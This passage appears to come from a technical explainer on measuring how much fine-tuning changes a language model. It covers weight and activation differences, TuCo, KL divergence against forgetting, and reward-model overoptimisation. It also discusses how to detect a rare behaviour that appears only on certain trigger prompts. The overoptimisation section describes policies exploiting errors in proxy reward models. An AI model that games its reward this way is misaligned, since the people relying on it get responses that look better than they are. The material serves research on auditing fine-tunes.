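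where Δ(i) is the change in weight i. The Fisher information, F, measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in each pair of weights.

Suppose the base model in the film example has one adjustable score per word. It raises e to the power of each score, then rescales the results into probabilities that sum to 1. Increasing the score for "good" by 0.1 raises its probability from 0.50 to about 0.525. The Fisher information for that score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the KL is about ½ × 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.00125 nats. Increasing all three scores by 0.058 changes the weights by the same total distance, but the rescaling cancels the increase, so the KL is zero.

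Altaf tested how much an update's direction matters in a real model. The Qwen3-0.6B base model solved 59.5% of GSM8K problems, and its chat version solved 64.5% with its own prompt format. Adding random updates to the base model's weight matrices, each the same size as the real update to that matrix, cut its score to between 4% and 6%. Random updates with the same singular values as the real ones lowered the score just as much, so the updates' size and rank can't explain the difference.

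On Wikipedia text, however, the real update did more damage. It raised perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among, from 18.1 to 50.1, while the random update raised it to 33.1. So even which update changed the model more depends on the text.

The experiment also weakens an argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Wu and colleagues argued that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weight matrices, another measure based on singular values. In Altaf's test, the real update changed the effective rank by 0.13%, and a random update that wrecked the model changed it by only 0.5%.

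### Drift during pretraining

A model's weights can also keep changing after its outputs have nearly settled. Kishino and colleagues followed five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with published pretraining checkpoints, from step 120,000 to step 130,000. They measured how far each model's weights, and its log probabilities for a fixed set of texts, had moved from their values at step 120,000.

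In each case, the squared distance grew roughly as the number of steps raised to some power. An exponent of 1 means that the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, as it does in a random walk. An exponent near 0 means that it hardly grows after the first few steps. The squared distance in log probabilities is proportional to their estimate of the KL, so the exponents also show how much each quantity grows between 1,000 and 10,000 steps:

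| Parameters | Exponent, weights | Exponent, log probabilities | Growth in squared weight distance | Growth in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3 times | 2.1 times |

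Kishino and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights give the same outputs, both because neurons can be swapped and because moving the weights in some directions hardly affects the outputs. They call their analysis of the causes preliminary. The second reason seems more likely over such a short period, since training may keep correcting drift that makes predictions worse but not drift in other directions.

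These models were late in pretraining, when the KL between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart was about 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte, compared with a median of 0.40 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards new behaviour, so its exponents may be different. Still, when the weights move twice as far, the change in the outputs may be much less than double.

### Reading the difference in activations

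Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has a list of numbers, and each layer takes these lists as input and adds to them. Comparing the lists between the base and fine-tuned models requires both models' weights and software that can read the lists during a run.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used such a comparison to find out what a model had been trained on. Their method works as follows:

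1. Run both models on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the original model's list from the tuned model's list for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all passages, separately for each position.
4. Translate each average into words that it resembles, using a method called Patchscope.
5. Add a scaled copy of the average to the tuned model's lists while it answers unrelated requests, and see what it writes.

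They tested 33 models trained on narrow data, such as documents about false baking facts, risky financial advice, or a word-guessing game. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they added the average difference, a model trained to love cats answered a request for a barista joke with "a cozy cat coffee".

To test how informative these traces were, they asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that it had found the broad aim, and a grade of 4 required specific details:

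| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses and 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The original models in this test were already chat models. Comparing the tuned models with the base models instead worked about as well in a smaller test on five of the baking-style tasks and two model families. The difference then also included all of the chat training.

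Minder and colleagues found few or no readable traces of ordinary chat tuning, whereas narrow training left clear ones. They think this is because the examples in narrow training all share a subject, so the model can lower its training error by always leaning towards that subject. Mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text kept GPT-5's average grade from rising above 2, which supports this explanation. But the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may account for some of the fading.

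The average difference can be small even when fine-tuning changed a lot. If training raises an activation by 1 on half the passages and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average difference is zero. Averaging the size of each passage's difference would detect this change, but wouldn't show what the change was about.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure the effect of fine-tuning on a single prompt. Their tuning contribution, or TuCo, requires running the tuned model and, at every layer, giving the same input to the base model's version of that layer. What the base layer would have added is the pretraining part, and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the fine-tuning part. Each part is summed over all the layers for the prompt's last token, where the model is about to start its response. If P and F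 are the sizes of the two totals,

TuCo = F / (P + F)

Suppose a model has two layers and one number per token. The base layers would add 3 and 2, while the tuned layers add 4 and 3. The pretraining total is 5 and the fine-tuning total is 1 + 1 = 2, so TuCo is 2/(5 + 2), or about 0.29. If the second tuned layer had added 1 instead of 3, the fine-tuning parts would be +1 and −1. They would cancel, and TuCo would be zero even though both layers had changed.

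As a check, Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on chat prompts and passages of web text. For eight of nine tuned models, a random chat prompt scored higher than a random web passage at least 89% of the time. For the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, the figure was 63%. One would expect this if fine-tuning mostly affects how a model handles conversations.

They also multiplied the fine-tuning part by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 while the models answered questions. On Llama 2 13B, a factor of 1.25 raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Choosing the best factor for each task improved average scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1% to 2.7%. The fine-tuning part therefore influences the answers, but these results don't establish that its size reliably measures how much the answers change.

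TuCo can rise while the difference between the base and tuned models at the final layer shrinks. This happened initially as Nuti and colleagues added more example refusals before a harmless question in prompts to Llama 2 7B. They suggest that the circuits formed during fine-tuning were becoming more active, even though the next token no longer changed.

The mathematical bound for TuCo is too loose to establish how TuCo relates to the change in outputs. It limits the difference between the two models' final activations using a ratio similar to TuCo, but the limit includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a 32-layer model where each base layer can pass on a change in its input at full size, that factor is 2³², or about 4 billion. TuCo is more useful for finding prompts on which fine-tuning is unusually active inside one model. The KL divergence between the two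 models' next-token probabilities on those prompts then shows whether that activity affects the output.

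## Checking the distance against behaviour

A distance is more useful if it predicts how much a model's abilities or behaviour have changed. Researchers have tested this mainly for how much a model forgets during fine-tuning and how much its reward rises. KL divergence predicts forgetting fairly well among fine-tunes on the same task but much less reliably across tasks.

### Distance and forgetting

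Fine-tuning on one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that predicts it. They started from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, already a chat model, and fine-tuned it separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they trained dozens of copies with different settings. They trained some by SFT, with maths solutions from DeepSeek R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, and others by GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. In a fourth experiment, they trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

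At the same accuracy on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by SFT. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL from the starting model to each fine-tuned copy, using prompts from the new task and no data from the old ones. They then fitted a curve that predicts forgetting from KL. For the language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

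The better-known R² of 0.96, which Lambert quotes without describing the experiment, comes from a toy problem. A small network learned to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label an 8 as any even digit. Further training used only the digits, and forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothing. At an R² of 0.96, the curve's typical error is about 20% of the standard deviation of forgetting. At 0.71 it is about 54%, so predictions for an individual language model are rough. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower R² to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

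The toy problem also shows how equally accurate models can end up at different distances from the base model. Suppose the network initially spreads its answers for an even digit equally over the five even labels. SFT on data that labels every even digit 0 would move it by a TV of 0.8. Reinforcement learning need not move it, because all five labels earn the reward.

To test whether distance causes the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which labels were closest to the network's own answers while always being correct. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the answers of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. These results are good evidence that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, not the algorithm used to train it, but both experiments used only the toy network.

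They also compared KL with other measures on the toy problem:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, starting to tuned | 0.96 |
| KL, tuned to starting | 0.93 |
| TV | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information on the old task | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Activation change | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

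The two directions of KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the table gives little reason to prefer one. TV may have done worse because it has an upper limit. The low scores for weight change fit the evidence that weight changes of the same size can affect outputs very differently. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning's weight updates were no longer sparse when they trained in 32-bit numbers, which supports the view that rounding causes much of the sparsity.

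### Two explanations for why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it reaches a solution close to the starting model. In the earlier example, the model solves a problem with algebra 45% of the time and with a diagram 5% of the time. Dropping the wrong answers leaves a 90–10 split between the two methods, at a tuned-to-starting KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The researchers prove that no always-correct model is closer to the starting model, and that an idealised form of reinforcement learning reaches this split. SFT on solutions that all use diagrams could produce an equally accurate model, but its KL would be ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

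Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree in *Retaining by Doing* that the benefit comes from training on the model's own current samples, but they explain it without relying on distance from the starting model. SFT minimises the KL from the target distribution to the model, which penalises the model for missing anything in the training data. The model's probability spreads out to cover that data, leaving less for what it learned before. Reinforcement learning minimises the KL in the other direction, so it can move the responses the model already samples towards the target and leave the rest unchanged.

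They illustrated this with a simulated model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Once the SFT version had learned the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reinforcement learning version kept the old curve largely intact. With only one bell curve, the result reversed, and the overlap fell by 0.64 for SFT and 0.70 for reinforcement learning. The explanation therefore depends on old and new abilities occupying fairly separate parts of a model's distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-part model, but its training target explicitly includes the old part.

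Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen chat models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points and left its scores on other tasks almost unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases.

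One of their results fits poorly with the argument about nearby solutions. They ran SFT on correct answers sampled from the starting model, which by definition come from the nearest always-correct distribution. The model still forgot a lot, probably because it was trained on at most five samples per prompt and partly memorised them, which moved it far from the distribution they came from. Drawing new samples at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

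### Does KL predict forgetting across tasks?

For two of the models, Chen and colleagues also reported the KL from the starting model to the tuned one, estimated on 100 examples of the new task. "Drop" is the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points:

| New task | Training | Llama 3.2 1B: KL | Drop | Qwen2.5 1.5B: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | SFT, own samples | 52.4 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 3.0 |
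| | SFT, larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| | GRPO | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | SFT, own samples | 39.3 | 34.6 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| | SFT, larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | SFT, own samples | 796.7 | 25.3 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| | SFT, larger model's answers | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

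The reported correlation between KL and forgetting is only 0.52, but it pools three tasks on which KL has very different scales. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama further from the base model than SFT on MMLU did, yet caused no forgetting. Calculated separately for each task from the same numbers, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

Most of that correlation comes from the large gap between GRPO and SFT. Of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot more in only two of six cases. KL can therefore separate a mild fine-tune from a drastic one on the same task, but these data don't show that it can rank two drastic ones.

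*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship between KL and forgetting in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The correlation was moderate and positive on one dataset and often negative on another. Each correlation used only six fine-tunes, so it would have to exceed 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

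Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting either. In *CFA* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model learned a navigation task with almost no loss on its worst-affected benchmark. When models of the same size learned to answer medical questions or solve puzzles instead, they lost 25% to 39% on their worst-affected benchmark.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points to a gap in the reasoning. The KL on an old task's prompts limits the loss on that task, but the KL on the new task's prompts does not. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.02 nats on the old prompts means that accuracy there can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because a language model has too many old tasks to check. For a few abilities that matter, though, it is practical to measure KL on prompts that use them,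 or simply to test the abilities.

### Distance and reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how reward changes with distance. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models against these imperfect copies and checked with the original whether the responses had really improved. As the KL from the starting model grew, the true reward rose roughly with its square root, then levelled off and fell as the models exploited the copies' errors. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

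true reward = d × (α − β ln d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With invented values of 1 and 0.5, the true reward is 1.00 at a KL of 1 nat, peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and falls back to 1.00 at 24 nats. The larger KL would show that a model at 24 nats had moved much further than one at 1 nat, but not that it was any better.

The relationship also depends on the method. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, improved and then over-optimised at smaller KLs than reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 responses moves the distribution by at most 1.8 nats. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the true reward at a given KL. This experiment doesn't support Lambert's claim that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance.

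*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in KL.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains the square root with a simple model in which the rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve. Responses k standard deviations above average have a frequency of very roughly e^(−k²/2), so concentrating on them takes a KL of about k²/2 nats. A KL of K nats can therefore raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is two standard deviations for 2 nats and four for 8 nats.

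The amount of preference data sets a second limit, because the data can identify only a limited number of good responses. With M comparisons, the reward gain stops growing once KL reaches roughly ln M, or 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons. In experiments with up to that many comparisons, this law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance. The law describes how much a given distance could improve a model under good conditions, so a large KL alone isn't evidence of a large improvement.

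### One fine-tune with opposite effects

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, compared Qwen3-1.7B with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data about the biology of ageing. The starting model was already an assistant, and both versions answered without reasoning first:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongevityBench (questions on ageing, answered with a letter) | 0.217 | 0.631 | +0.414 |
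| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.384 | 0.220 | −0.164 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.700 | 0.066 | −0.634 |

These changes are too large to be chance. Even the smallest, on MMLU-Pro, has an interval from −0.203 to −0.125.

The frequency of correct answers can't change by more than TV, so the average TV between the two versions must be at least 0.41 on LongevityBench and 0.63 on GSM8K. These distances are large, but they have no sign, so they wouldn't show that the model had improved on LongevityBench and nearly stopped solving GSM8K problems. Averaging the scores also obscures this, because the three changes average to a fall of 0.128.

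Always giving the same letter would have scored 0.539 on LongevityBench, only 0.092 less than the tuned model. Much of the model's gain may come from learning which answers are common or how to give them. Xu and Chen say the gain is consistent with training on the same question formats and doesn't show general knowledge of the field. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that a formatting mismatch can look like a lost ability on a benchmark. Such a mismatch could account for some of the fall on GSM8K.

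### Comparing responses by meaning

TV and KL count a paraphrase as a change like any other, whereas a distance between embeddings depends more on what the responses mean. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 32 models the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks and collected one response per prompt from each model. They embedded each response and defined the distance between two models as the average Euclidean distance between the embeddings of their responses to the same prompt.

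This method needs no weights, token probabilities or correct answers, so it also works for commercial models. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family. Three other embedding models ranked the model pairs similarly (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93), so the results don't depend much on the choice of embedding. A second distance, which compared how each model's responses relate to one another without matching them by prompt, gave weaker family groupings (14 of 32).

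The method can miss a change when a model's answers vary. Suppose the base model answers "good" or "bad" equally often, and the embeddings of these answers are 1 apart. Two runs of the base model would differ half the time, for an average distance of 0.5. If fine-tuning made the model always say "good", its average distance from the base model would also be 0.5, so the method would not detect the change.

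The remedy is to draw at least two responses per prompt from each model, double the distance between the models, and subtract the average distance within each. This gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for two runs of the base model and 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the base and tuned models. Qiao and colleagues drew one response per prompt and acknowledge that their distances include this random variation.

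Similar embeddings don't guarantee equally good answers. In the earlier pastry problem, an answer with the wrong total of $894 would probably have almost the same embedding as one with the correct total of $694. The closest pair in the study was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released more than two years apart. The prompts were benchmark questions, which reveal little about how models refuse requests or give advice. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, embedding distance is most useful alongside a classifier. If the classifier easily tells their outputs apart but the corrected embedding distance is small, fine-tuning probably changed the wording more than the content.

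### Rare behaviour

Any distance averaged over ordinary prompts can miss changes in rare behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's response to one prompt in 10,000 and nothing else. TV is at most 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others, so the average is at most 0.0001. Even an ideal judge would then tell which model wrote an output at most 50.005% of the time.

With n held-out texts, the 5% threshold lies 1.645/(2√n) above one half, as in the classifier test. Setting this margin equal to 0.00005 gives

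n = (1.645 / 0.0001)², or about 270 million texts

Even then, the test's power would be only about 50%. Real fine-tuning also changes ordinary responses, so a classifier might score 97% by recognising the model's style. The rare change would add almost nothing to that figure.

The accuracy test needs so many texts because the judge must guess on the 9,999 prompts where nothing changed, and those guesses add only noise. Counting the behaviour directly avoids this. Suppose the base model never gives a certain dangerous answer and the tuned model gives it once in 10,000 responses. Collecting five such answers would take about 50,000 responses from each model. If the models were equally likely to give the answer, the chance that all five came from the tuned model would be 1 in 32, or about 0.03.

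The test requires a program that recognises the behaviour almost without error. If the program raised one false alarm per 1,000 responses, it would wrongly flag about 50 of each model's 50,000, and five extra flags would not stand out. The test would then need about 570,000 responses from each model.

Targeted prompts help far more. If the tester knows which prompts trigger the behaviour, three responses from each model can be enough. If all three from the tuned model show it and none from the base model does, the p-value is 0.05, because only one of the 20 ways to divide six responses into two groups of three gives that result.

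| Test | Responses needed from both models together |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ideal judge on ordinary prompts | 270 million |
| Counting the behaviour, one false alarm per 1,000 | 1.1 million |
| Counting the behaviour, no false alarms | 100,000 |
| Prompts known to trigger the behaviour | 6 |

A smaller effect takes more responses to detect, but still a manageable number. If fine-tuning raised the rate of a behaviour on the targeted prompts from 10% to 30%, about 50 responses from each model would be enough to detect the increase four times in five.

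Knowing what to target is the hard part. The sampling plan above uses 2,000 prompts, so it has an 82% chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. Estimating KL from the models' own probabilities doesn't solve this, because the sample still has to include a prompt with the trigger. For narrow fine-tuning, the activation differences described in the previous section can suggest a subject to test. If none of 300 independent responses in a targeted test shows the behaviour, its rate on prompts of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence.
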